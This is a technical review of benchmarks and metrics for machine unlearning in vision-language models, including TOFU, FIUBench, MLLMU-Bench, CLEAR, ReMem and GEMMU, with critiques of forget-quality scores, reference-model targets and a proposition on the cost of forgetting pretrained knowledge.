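The truth ratio can also look acceptable when a model has stopped working. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.2-Vision scored 4.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-L for the retained people but 42.1 on the truth ratio. It could barely write a matching answer, yet it still ranked some prepared answers sensibly. So the truth ratio on the retain set needs to be read alongside a score for written answers.

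### Comparing the whole distribution with the reference model

Averages can hide differences between models, so TOFU and FIUBench compare all the truth ratios on the forget set at once. They use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. For each value $x$, let $F_1(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's truth ratios that are at most $x$, and $F_2(x)$ the same share for the reference model. The test finds the widest gap between the two curves,

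$$D = \sup_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

and converts it to a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that wide if both samples came from the same distribution.

Suppose the forget set has five questions. The reference model's truth ratios are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and the unlearned model's are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2. Three of the unlearned model's five values are at or below $x = 0.3$, and none of the reference model's are, so the gap there is 0.6. No other point has a wider gap. With so few questions, the p-value is 0.36, and the test doesn't detect a difference between the models. In FIUBench's default forget set of 400 questions, the same gap would give a p-value of around $10^{-62}$.

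Papers call this p-value, or its logarithm, forget quality. A p-value near 1 (logarithm near 0) means the test finds no difference between the unlearned model and the reference model, and a very negative logarithm means the test still detects a difference. Because the p-value depends heavily on the number of questions, it isn't comparable between a 1% and a 10% forget set.

Maini and colleagues chose this test over ones that compare only averages, and they used truth ratios because raw probabilities can vary with the random seed. In an encouraging check of the method, Llama-2-7B and Phi, a smaller model, had similar truth ratios after training on the same retain set (p = 0.90). A model trained on all the data differed sharply from the reference model on the forget set (p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹).

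Ma and colleagues give a p-value of 0.05 as the usual threshold for a significant difference and equate it with a logarithm below −5.0, but the logarithm of 0.05 is −1.3 in base 10 and −3.0 in the natural base. The base matters for borderline results. On Llama-3.2-Vision, gradient difference scored −1.40, which is a significant difference from the reference model if the logarithm is base 10 (p = 0.04) but not if it is natural (p = 0.25).

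A more serious weakness is that forget quality depends on how the answers are worded. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a Llama 3.1 model forget 1% of TOFU. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word. TOFU computes truth ratios from reworded answers, and on those the unlearned model had become more like the reference model. When they used the original answers in the same calculation, forget quality dropped to −31.05.

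They propose a different measure, FADE, that doesn't depend on prepared answers. It has both models write answers and checks how likely each model finds the other's:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\!\left[\log \frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\!\left[\log \frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

where $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities under the reference model and the unlearned model. The result is zero if the two behave identically. For the patient, a reference model might write ibuprofen on one try and Lipitor on another, so a model that always refuses would do badly on the first term. Cho and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question and found that many methods had moved the model further from the reference than it was before unlearning. They tested text-only models and image generators, and none of the multimodal benchmarks described so far uses FADE.

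### Why zero is the wrong target

The ideal forget-set score isn't zero, although papers usually mark these scores with a downward arrow. FIUBench's reference model still gets 13.3 out of 100 on exact match with LLaVA-Phi and 14.8 with Llama-3.2-Vision, because it guesses some answers correctly. For instance, the FIUBench examples mention only four drugs, so a model that has learned about 380 other patients has a fair chance of naming the right one. LLaVA's exact match is only 3.4% before any training, which suggests that most of the correct guesses come from patterns in the retain set.

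Refusal training lowers exact match to 6.9 on LLaVA-Phi and 0.3 on Llama-3.2-Vision, well below the reference models' scores. Under a downward arrow, which means lower is better, these results count as better forgetting than the reference models show.

On a multiple-choice question with four equally plausible options, a model without the knowledge should still be right about 25% of the time by guessing. Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that an ideal model would be indistinguishable from random guessing, but in the accompanying formula the model chooses the likeliest option other than the correct one, which would produce an accuracy of zero.

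Scores on GEMMU, the benchmark that Chew and colleagues built from real-world knowledge, come close to that zero. On held-out examples of the forgotten concepts, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 4.33% on picture questions and 0.00% on name questions after gradient difference, and 4.54% on picture questions after RMU. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 3.07% on picture questions after SCRUB and 2.48% after RMU. The benchmark's printed examples offer four options. With that format, someone guessing on 100 independent questions would get five or fewer right about once in eight million attempts.

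To be wrong that reliably, a model must have some information about which option is right. Methods that penalise correct answers would be expected to produce roughly this pattern. The held-out questions use new wording and may use different wrong options in a different order, so the model can't be avoiding a memorised letter. Someone could then recover the forgotten fact by asking repeatedly and seeing which option the model never chooses.

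Another possible explanation is that the models responded with gibberish, which a scoring program would probably mark wrong. Chew and colleagues don't say how they treat unreadable replies, but their other results make this explanation plausible for gradient difference. On name questions that call for a written answer, its ROUGE-L was 0.00 on both models, and a fluent but wrong sentence would normally share a few words with the correct one. The same models wrote good answers about retained concepts, with ROUGE-L above 70, so any breakdown was specific to the forgotten concepts.

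Under either explanation, the model differs from one that never learned the concepts. Its behaviour reveals which concepts it was meant to forget, and an accuracy of 25% would have been stronger evidence of forgetting than 0%.

MLLMU-Bench has a related problem, since its results include no reference model. Gradient ascent lowered LLaVA's multiple-choice accuracy on the 5% forget set from 51.7% to 44.4%. The drop seems small, but the target accuracy is unknown and could be 40% or 25%.

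### What the averages hide

Most papers merge several scores into one or two headline numbers. In FIUBench, the average for forget quality isn't the plain mean of the columns next to it. Ma and colleagues weight them as follows:

$$S = 0.5\,\hat{S}_{KS} + 0.15\,(1 - S_{EM}) + 0.2\,(1 - S_{MIA}) + 0.15\,(1 - S_{APE})$$

$\hat{S}_{KS}$ is the logarithm from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, rescaled so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. $S_{EM}$ is exact match, $S_{MIA}$ is the score from membership inference, and $S_{APE}$ is exact match on reworded questions. For the LLaVA-Phi reference model, in points out of 100, this gives

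$$50 + 0.15 \times 86.7 + 0.2 \times 87.7 + 0.15 \times 85.3 = 93.3$$

which agrees with the published figure, whereas a plain mean would be 89.9. The other LLaVA-Phi averages also fit, but only if the worst model's logarithm was about −26. The lowest in the published results is −21.7, so the scale probably includes a model that Ma and colleagues left out of the table. For Llama-3.2-Vision, no single worst value reproduces all the averages.

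Under this formula, a model that matches the reference model scores less than 100, and falling below the reference adds points. On Llama-3.2-Vision, gradient ascent cut exact match to 1.6, against 14.8 for the reference model, so it gets about three points more than the reference from the last three terms. It gets about three points less on the first term and finishes at 93.2, compared with 93.4 for the reference model.

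Gradient ascent looks almost perfect on LLaVA-Phi as well, with a forget quality of 92.9 against 93.3. But its average utility fell from the reference model's 88.6 to 42.5. On the retain set, the judge's score dropped from 83.3 to 10.0 and ROUGE-L from 93.7 to 50.6, slightly below what the model scored before it had learned about anyone. On Llama-3.2-Vision, average utility fell from 85.3 to 11.7. Forget quality alone doesn't show that gradient ascent also erased most of what the model had learned about the retained people.

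The utility average is itself a generous one, because it is a plain mean, in which a good score can make up for a terrible one. Maini and colleagues use a harmonic mean for TOFU's utility:

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_n}}$$

This stays close to the smallest of the scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and is zero if any of them is zero. It would give gradient ascent 25.5 instead of 42.5 on LLaVA-Phi when applied to FIUBench's four utility scores. On Llama-3.2-Vision it would give 0, because accuracy on general image tests fell to 0.

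The harmonic mean causes trouble when researchers apply it to forgetting, as Dontsov and colleagues do in CLEAR. Their forget metric is the harmonic mean of ROUGE-L, the probability score and the rescaled truth ratio on the forget set, and lower is supposed to be better. A single collapsed component is enough to bring it to zero. Their Forget Quality is a separate number, which compares truth ratios with those of the reference model. These are the main results on LLaVA:

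| Model | Forget metric | Forget Quality | Retain metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Before unlearning | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| SCRUB | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| LLMU | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| DPO | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Here, too, the reference model's forget metric is well above zero. The methods that reach 0.00 also have a retain metric of 0.00, so they have destroyed the knowledge they were supposed to keep. DPO, at 0.22, comes closest to the reference while keeping most of that knowledge. Ranking the methods by lowest forget metric would place DPO behind three that ruined the model.

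Dontsov and colleagues report different figures for some of these methods in their breakdown by picture and text data. For example, gradient difference gets a retain metric of 0.51 there when it unlearns both kinds of data together. That row is identical to the one for simple fine-tuning on the retain set in the main results, so it may be a copying error.

Forget Quality has the opposite problem, since the model scores 0.85 before any unlearning and no method scores higher. DPO lowered the forget metric from 0.35 to 0.22, which removed most of the gap, but its Forget Quality fell by 0.01. On QwenVL2 the starting value is 0.97, so a model that has forgotten nothing is only 0.03 below a perfect score.

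This seems to be a side effect of a change by Dontsov and colleagues, who replaced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value with 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. They compared the two by training ten models on growing shares of the data, from 10% to 100%, and measuring how far each was from the model trained on everything. The Jensen-Shannon distance changed steadily, while the p-value was the same at 10% and 20% and out of order around 60% and 80%. But when the forget set is only a tenth of the data, a score must also clearly separate a model that knows those people from one that doesn't. In CLEAR's text-only tests, which kept the p-value, the Llama-2 model had a log p-value of −3.92 before unlearning, clearly different from the reference model's 0.

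*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which tests text-only models, reports forget quality, utility, the forget-set truth ratio and a membership-inference score separately. It cites earlier work finding that no single unlearning metric is both faithful and robust. In FIUBench and CLEAR, the reference model's value in each column is a better target than the highest or lowest possible score. A method has to come close to that value on both the forget set and the retain set. By that standard, DPO and LLMU are the most successful methods in CLEAR's main results, and gradient ascent fails in both benchmarks.

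## Had the model learned the invented facts before it was told to forget them?

A low score on the forget set is evidence of forgetting only if the model knew the answers beforehand. A model that never learned Gina Silva's blood type will fail to give it after any unlearning method. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, argue that the main multimodal benchmarks have this problem. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on FIUBench and on MLLMU-Bench, and on both it scored well below the maximum on ROUGE-L, a language-model judge's score and exact match. Exact match, which checks for the private details, was especially low. They conclude that the unlearning results are unreliable, because nobody can measure the removal of something the model never stored.

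### Looking at the model's probabilities

Kwon and colleagues picked 20 people at random from each benchmark, showed the fine-tuned model their portraits and gave it the start of a sentence, "The name of the person in the image is". They then measured the probability the model gave each token of the correct name. Inverse perplexity is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so it reaches 100% only if the model is certain of the whole name. Min-k% averages only the least likely tokens, here the bottom 10%, to detect when a model has learned only part of a name. Since names have few tokens, the bottom 10% is usually just one token.

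| Benchmark the model trained on | Min-k% (%) | Inverse perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FIUBench | 0.05 | 4.25 |
| MLLMU-Bench | 0.41 | 9.76 |
| ReMem, their own benchmark | 7.33 | 33.65 |

On average, then, the FIUBench model gave the hardest part of a name a probability of about 1 in 2,000. For comparison, Kwon and colleagues ran the same test on the original LLaVA with 20 public figures, such as Donald Trump, after checking that the model already knew them. Those names scored high on both measures.

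Comparing FIUBench's invented names with those of public figures is unfair, because a language model would probably predict "Trump" after "Donald" without any picture, while nothing about "Gina" points to "Silva". The sentence opening may also lower FIUBench's scores, since the stored answer to the question about Gina's name is just "Gina Silva." A model can learn to give that reply and still assign the name a low probability at the end of a sentence it never trained on. ReMem is the better comparison because its names are also invented, and they score much higher.

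The researchers also used causal tracing to look for the layers that retrieve a fact. They asked for the name of "this person in the image", replaced "this person" with something irrelevant, and then restored the original activations layer by layer. If restoring a layer made the right name likely again, that layer had helped to retrieve it. Restoring certain layers had a clear effect when the question was about a public figure, as did restoring early layers in the model trained on ReMem. In the models trained on FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench, the effects were tiny or scattered. But if a model gives the right name almost no probability to begin with, there is almost nothing to restore, so the tracing probably adds little to the finding about probabilities.

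### Too few questions, or the wrong kind?

Kwon and colleagues blame the older benchmarks' small number of questions per person and lack of easy questions. To test the effect of the number of questions, they trained separate models on between 20 and 200 questions about one invented person. ROUGE and exact match rose with the number of questions. Perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the correct answer, generally fell as the number of questions rose to 160, then jumped at 180. They take the jump as a sign of overfitting.

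For the second, they distinguish single-hop from multi-hop questions. A single-hop question gives the person's name along with the picture ("Given that this is Anika Sharma-Nguyen, what is their address?"), so the model only has to recall a fact. In a multi-hop question, which this report calls a picture question, the model must first recognise the person. With the total number of questions fixed, the model did best on both kinds when 70% of its training questions were single-hop.

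Both experiments used a single person, so a model could answer correctly without looking at the face. Neither tests whether a model can tell 400 faces apart, which may well be the harder part of FIUBench.

The explanation for the second result also seems weak. Kwon and colleagues appeal to the "multi-hop curse", in which a model learns that A is B and that B is C but can't work out that A is C. They cite *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, where Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught a small Gemma 3 model about 100 invented people. When the model had learned to go from a picture to a name and from a name to a favourite number, it could go from the picture to the number 65% of the time, compared with only 11% when it started from a written description of the person. So the curse is real, but much milder for pictures. When Wen and colleagues trained the model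 directly on pictures and numbers, it got every number right from a new picture.

FIUBench trains the model directly in this way. All of its questions go from a picture to a fact, and the model never has to join two facts it learned separately. The curse therefore can't explain why a model fails on questions it trained on, although single-hop questions might still help by repeating the facts in an easier form.

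The case for using more pictures is stronger. Wen and colleagues found that when they trained on one picture per person, accuracy on a new picture started to fall after 25 epochs. When they used a different picture in every epoch, accuracy was high and did not show this decline.

### ReMem

Kwon and colleagues built ReMem to fix these problems. It has only 20 invented people, each with 100 images and 100 questions, of which 70 are single-hop and 30 multi-hop. Gemini 2.5, a Google language model, wrote the profiles, and the questions come from templates. Google's image generator Nano Banana made one anchor portrait per person and then varied the pose, clothing and background. A face-recognition model filtered out pictures that no longer looked like the same person, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand. A held-out test set uses different question templates and picture layouts.

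One of the 20 is Rohan Kishor Patel, a software engineer who earns $120,000 and has seasonal allergies and student debt. His profile lists 14 facts besides his appearance, so 100 questions come to about seven per fact. Over five epochs, the model sees each fact about 35 times. In FIUBench, the model has to learn 20 times as many people and sees a typical fact only about ten times over ten epochs.

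The extra repetition worked. These are the learning-stage results, out of 100:

| Model | Exact match, training questions | Exact match, held-out test | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 13.3 | 13.4 | 18.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after | 91.5 | 81.3 | 95.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, before | 11.3 | 10.7 | 17.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, after | 96.4 | 88.0 | 98.1 |

The scores on the held-out test matter most, since they show that the model hadn't just memorised particular pictures and wordings. But the starting scores are rather high. LLaVA got 13% of the details right before it had learned any of the invented facts, against 3.4% of the keywords in a similar check on FIUBench. This may be because a model can guess some details from the name in the question, such as Rohan's email address (Rohan.K.Patel@example.com) and his religion (Hinduism).

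ReMem also makes the test less realistic. Like TOFU, FIUBench is meant to imitate private individuals, who rarely appear in training data, but someone with 100 photographs and 100 questions about them is closer to a minor celebrity. Strong memorisation makes forgetting easier to measure, but the test may then be less like the cases that the right to be forgotten usually concerns.

### Is the charge right?

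Ma and colleagues, who designed FIUBench, report that their judge's score for LLaVA-Phi-mini-3B rose from 0.07 before the learning stage to 85.8 out of 100 after it, and for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B from 0.09 to 82.1. (The starting values may be on the judge's original scale of 0 to 1, which would make them 7 and 9 out of 100.) ROUGE-L also rose, to 93.3 and 87.9.

The unlearning results suggest that the model had learned the private details, which a high score from the judge doesn't guarantee. After KL minimisation, LLaVA-Phi still produced 41.2% of the private keywords for the people in the forget set, while the reference model produced only 13.3%. The learning stage must have taught LLaVA-Phi at least enough about these people to account for the difference.

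Kwon and colleagues tested neither of the models used in the FIUBench paper, and their training probably differed too. Ma and colleagues trained for ten epochs, apparently with ordinary fine-tuning. For ReMem, Kwon and colleagues trained for five epochs with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. If they did the same for FIUBench, their model was trained on each fact half as many times. The choice of metric explains some of the gap, since the prefix test is harsher than a judge's score. It can't explain all of it, because LLaVA-1.5-7B also did badly on the judge's score and ROUGE-L. Kwon and colleagues therefore found that LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't learn FIUBench well under their training, which doesn't establish that the dataset is flawed.

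The criticism that the model hadn't learned the invented facts well is much stronger for MLLMU-Bench. In the benchmark's own paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly filled in 25.8% of the blanks about people in the forget set after fine-tuning and before any unlearning. It filled in 17.4% for celebrities who weren't in the fine-tuning data. Gradient ascent lowered the forget-set figure to 17.2%. The paper's other model, Idefics2-8B, started at 44.8%.

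*AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, repeated the learning stage. Afterwards, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 39.2% of the multiple-choice questions about the invented people in the forget set, compared with 52.4% for the celebrities, whom it had not been trained on in that stage. The result depended heavily on the model, as the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.0% on the forget set.

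*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) makes the most direct check. Before any unlearning, the original model must beat the reference model by at least 15 points on the forget set and score within 3 points of it on the retain set. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed this check on MLLMU-Bench after eight epochs, with 18.9% correct against 6.2% for the reference.

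That 12.7-point gap is 2.8 standard errors, so the model had learned something, and it would have passed a threshold of 12 points. But every unlearning method's score has to fall within that gap. With 100 questions, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, so most differences between methods would be too small to distinguish from noise.

Khan and colleagues then trained harder on 97 of the biographies, for 16 epochs at ten times the learning rate. The model named the right person in 62.2% of cases, and the reference model in none. So a model can learn MLLMU-Bench's material, and the weak learning is largely due to the usual training recipe. A failed learning stage is also easy to miss. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, they deliberately cut training too short, to a single epoch. The run finished normally, but the gain specific to the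 forget set fell from 31 points to 2.

Kwon and colleagues also misdescribe MLLMU-Bench. Their comparison of benchmarks lists it as having one question per person and no test set, but it has at least 14 questions per person and a test set of altered portraits and reworded questions. The single question may come from misreading the paper by Liu and colleagues, whose appendix describes fine-tuning on a generated description of each profile. It isn't clear why the comparison lists no test set. It also lists no single-hop questions for MLLMU-Bench, though half of the benchmark's questions identify the person by name and so, like single-hop questions, skip recognition.

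### What happened when models unlearned ReMem

With the learning stage secured, Kwon and colleagues had the models forget four of the 20 people, using five standard methods. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with single-hop questions before the slash and multi-hop questions after it:

| Method | Exact match, retain set | Exact match, forget set | Exact match, held-out test | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
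| Gradient ascent | 56.7 / 52.2 | 27.1 / 28.3 | 35.7 / 26.8 | 52.3 / 50.6 |
| Gradient difference | 74.6 / 69.6 | 28.6 / 30.8 | 41.1 / 35.7 | 52.7 / 54.3 |
| KL minimisation | 56.7 / 51.8 | 27.1 / 26.7 | 33.9 / 28.6 | 51.9 / 50.7 |
| DPO | 71.4 / 63.4 | 42.1 / 40.8 | 50.0 / 35.7 | 54.9 / 57.2 |
| NPO | 50.5 / 45.1 | 21.8 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 21.4 | 52.2 / 50.7 |

No method did well. NPO made the model forget the most, but the model also lost about half of what it should have kept. Gradient difference preserved the most. On single-hop questions, every method caused less forgetting when the wording and picture were new, which suggests that some of the forgetting was tied to the training questions. Unlearning was less effective on the 13B model, where NPO left 36.1% of the single-hop answers in place, compared with 21.8% on the 7B model. General ability declined little. The 7B model's largest drop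 on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, was from 71.3 to 68.7.

The last column is a score that Kwon and colleagues devised to show how deeply a method had erased a fact. To compute it, they collect all the values that an attribute takes in the dataset, such as every job. They give the model the picture and a sentence opening like "The job of the person in the image is", and rank all the candidates by how likely the model finds them. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidates and the true answer has rank $r$, then

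$$\text{Exposure} = \frac{|\mathcal{A}| - r}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \times 100$$

With 20 jobs, a true answer in first place scores 100, in tenth place 52.6 and in last place 0. Kwon and colleagues treat lower as better. But a model that knows nothing about the person would put the true answer in a random place. Its average rank would be $(|\mathcal{A}|+1)/2$, which gives

$$\frac{|\mathcal{A}| - \frac{|\mathcal{A}|+1}{2}}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \times 100 = 50$$

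A model that never learned the facts should therefore score about 50, and a score near 0 would be as suspicious as multiple-choice accuracy far below chance. The 7B scores range from 50.6 to 57.2. One random rank among 20 candidates has a standard deviation of about 30 points, so an average over 14 facts for each of four people would have a standard error of about 4, which makes most of the scores indistinguishable from chance. A reference model might also score slightly above 50, since some of the answers are guessable.

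Kwon and colleagues instead call NPO's Exposure high and take it as a warning that the method only masks the answers at the surface. NPO's scores of 52.2 and 50.7 on the 7B model don't support that. Their argument is stronger for DPO on the 13B model, which scored 62.9 and 66.1. The exact-match scores are better evidence that knowledge survived on the 7B model, because they stayed above 20% after every method, compared with 13.3% before the model learned the invented facts.

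They don't report Exposure for the model before unlearning, but Lee and colleagues do. After training on ReMem, their LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 56.9, 69.1 and 65.6 on forget sets of one, two and three people, while its exact match was between 91.7 and 94.4. A model that answers nine questions in ten correctly thus ranks the true answer only moderately better than chance. Full knowledge and none are perhaps 7 to 19 points apart on this scale, not 50, which leaves a method little room to show a difference. One possible reason for the small gap is that the model gives common answers, such as "software engineer", a high probability whoever is in the picture.

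Scores below 50 are also possible. When Lee and colleagues tested methods for forgetting one person, three scored between 36.4 and 40.5. This affects another original finding, that Exposure rose as the forget set grew from 5% to 20% of the people even though the models gave fewer correct answers. Kwon and colleagues again interpret this as superficial masking. But if the scores began below 50, the rise would bring the model closer to one never trained on these people.

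ReMem's results are unstable because it has so few people. When Lee and colleagues used KL minimisation to make the model forget one person, it still answered 86.7% of the forget-set questions and 98.9% of the retain-set questions correctly. With two people to forget, those figures fell to 0.0% and 5.2%.

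## Is forgetting an invented person like forgetting something learned in pretraining?

ReMem shows that longer training can fix a weak learning stage, but the model still learns the invented facts in a few epochs of fine-tuning just before unlearning. It would normally learn a real person's details during pretraining, along with the rest of its knowledge. Chew and colleagues argue that this difference makes benchmarks of invented people too easy, and they designed GEMMU partly to test this claim.

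### Real and invented concepts side by side

GEMMU covers 139 real concepts in four categories: people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Each concept is in either the forget set or the retain set. Chew and colleagues collected pictures from the internet, checked them by hand, and used 5 pictures of each concept for unlearning and 10 for testing. Questions identify the concept by picture or by name, and are multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank or open-ended. The models already know these concepts, so they don't have to be taught them first. Before unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 74.9% of the multiple-choice picture questions about the forget set, and Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 88.8%.

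For comparison, Chew and colleagues added two subsets of 40 invented concepts each and fine-tuned the models on them. One reuses CLEAR's invented people, and the other consists of invented landmarks, such as the Opal Tower in Sydney and the Scarlet Whispers Abbey.

They then compared real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones. They ran NPO on all four subsets with identical settings and tracked the score on picture questions as a share of its starting value. On both models, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first epoch, while the pretrained knowledge decayed much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. Chew and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to methods that either forgot almost nothing or ruined the model.

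The experiment shows that models forget real concepts more slowly than invented ones, but slower forgetting doesn't necessarily mean more damage to the rest of the model. A higher learning rate would speed it up, and the curves track only the forget set, so they don't show what else the model would lose. The paired concepts also differ in more than when the model learned them. A model has probably seen Berlin Cathedral in many captions and articles, and the Opal Tower only in one short fine-tuning run. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) controls for how often each fact occurs in the pretraining data of OLMo-7B, a language model, but GEMMU has no such control. Chew and colleagues also used LoRA both to teach the invented concepts and to unlearn them, and they warn that full fine-tuning may behave differently.

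The benchmark's main results come closer to measuring how much unlearning damages knowledge the model should keep. With settings tuned for each model, NPO lowered Qwen3-VL's multiple-choice accuracy from 88.8% to 68.6% on pictures of the concepts to forget, and from 86.7% to 65.4% on pictures of the concepts to keep, a slightly larger drop.

### Forgetting celebrities

In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) used LLaVA-1.5-13B and data from MLLMU-Bench to compare the damage from forgetting fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge. For the fine-tuned case, they taught the model facts about 100 invented people and made it forget 50 of them. For the pretrained case, they picked 45 of the 153 celebrities whom MLLMU-Bench uses only to check for side effects. The model already answered questions about these 45 well, and they made it forget 20 and keep 25.

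Gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO all reduced accuracy on the forget set, for both invented people and celebrities. But after forgetting celebrities, the model lost over 90% of its original score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, while after forgetting invented people it lost at most about 10%. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model how a celebrity relates to other people and things, which makes it hard to remove the celebrity alone.

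A loss of 90% for forgetting 20 people is so large that the training set-up may be partly responsible. Kawakami and colleagues mention LoRA for the invented people but not for the celebrities. If they updated all the weights in the celebrity runs, gradient ascent could have done far more damage for that reason alone. The choice of weights made a large difference in another of their experiments, where gradient ascent on both the projector and the language model cut the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1, but gradient ascent on the language model alone cut it to 48.8. The number of people can't explain the 90% loss, since the celebrity runs had fewer to forget.

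Forgetting invented people can also damage a model's general ability. When Kawakami and colleagues split the same 50 invented people into five requests of ten and unlearned them one after another, the model had lost almost all of its general ability by the fifth request. The small loss in their main comparison therefore depends on unlearning all 50 people at once, and in practice the requests are unlikely to arrive together.

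*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) offers independent evidence, from text-only models, that the order in which a model learns its data affects unlearning. The paper fine-tunes models on the same four datasets, placing the one to be unlearned first, second, third or fourth, and finds that the same unlearning procedure produces different results. Because all four positions come after pretraining, the experiment supports this general idea more than the specific claim about pretrained knowledge.

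### A proof that forgetting must cost something

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the pretrained model and $\theta_u$ those after unlearning. The score $s_{\text{target}}$ measures how well a model knows the concept to forget, and $s_{\text{keep}}$ measures how well it knows other concepts. Both could be average log-likelihoods of correct answers. Forgetting succeeds when $s_{\text{target}}$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, so the score has to fall by at least $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$. The drop in retention is $s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_u)$.

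Part I of their Proposition 1 is about a concept that the model learned through fine-tuning, which moved its parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. The original model didn't know the concept, so going back to $\theta_0$ meets the threshold at zero cost relative to $\theta_0$.

Part II is about a concept that $\theta_0$ already knows. It makes three assumptions about all models in some neighbourhood of $\theta_0$, where $\delta$ is the change in parameters:

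- A1, limited sensitivity: the target score can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, so $|s_{\text{target}}(\theta) - s_{\text{target}}(\theta')| \le K\|\theta - \theta'\|$.
- A2, little room for improvement: the original model is nearly optimal on the concepts to keep, so $\|\nabla s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_0)\| \le \varepsilon_0$ for a small $\varepsilon_0$.
- A3, a quadratic penalty: every change hurts the other concepts by an amount that grows with the square of its size,

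$$s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_0 + \delta) \le s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_0) + \langle \nabla s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_0), \delta\rangle - \frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

The proof also requires $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$. It starts from A1, which implies that lowering the target score by $\gamma$ takes a move of at least $\|\delta\| \ge \gamma/K$. By A2, a move of that length can improve the other concepts by at most $\varepsilon_0\|\delta\|$, and by A3 it also costs them $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2$. The net cost is therefore at least

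$$\|\delta\|\left(\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\| - \varepsilon_0\right)$$

The extra condition makes the bracket positive at the shortest allowed move, and the expression only grows from there. Substituting $\|\delta\| = \gamma/K$ gives

$$s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_u) \ge \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0$$

If $K = 2$, $\mu = 4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.5$, the condition holds because $0.5 < 1$, and the model has to move at least 0.5 units. At that distance the penalty is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ and the largest possible improvement is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so forgetting carries a net penalty of at least 0.25. A move of 1 unit would carry a net penalty of at least 1.5. If $\mu$ were 2, the penalty at the shortest move would be 0.25, the same as the largest possible improvement, so a net penalty would no longer be guaranteed. Chew and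 colleagues don't estimate these constants for any real model.

### How much the proof settles

Chew and colleagues call A3 a strong assumption and present the bound as conditional. I think the argument depends mostly on A3, which applies to every direction in which the parameters could move. A3 would be false if even one direction lowered the target score without affecting the other concepts, and the dispute is largely about whether such directions exist. Methods that project their updates away from directions important to other knowledge, like the one in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), rely on such directions existing.

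GEMMU's results fit A2 poorly. After refusal training, LLaVA filled in 6.1% of the blanks in picture questions about the concepts to forget, down from 51.6%. On the concepts to keep, the same score rose from 40.4% to 87.8%, presumably because the method also trained on other pictures of them. A model that can improve that much did not start near its best. Chew and colleagues could reply that the damage fell on knowledge outside the retain set, but GEMMU's main results don't include a general test that would detect it.

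Returning to $\theta_0$ removes the invented people in the forget set, but also those in the retain set, whom the model learned in the same fine-tuning. MLLMU-Bench or FIUBench would count that as a total failure. Chew and colleagues find zero damage only because they compare the result with a model that never knew the retained people either. Part I therefore proves that a developer who keeps a copy of the old model can undo an entire fine-tuning, but not how hard it is to remove 20 people out of 400.

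### What invented people make possible

Forgetting is harder to measure for real concepts than for invented ones. One of GEMMU's name questions asks which country Berlin Cathedral is in and offers Italy, Canada, France and Germany. A model that had never come across the building would still choose Germany because of the name. Without a reference model, we can't know how many other questions such a model would get right.

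With invented people, researchers know exactly how often the model saw each invented fact, and they can train a reference model and share it. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* uses reference models for TOFU that another group had released.

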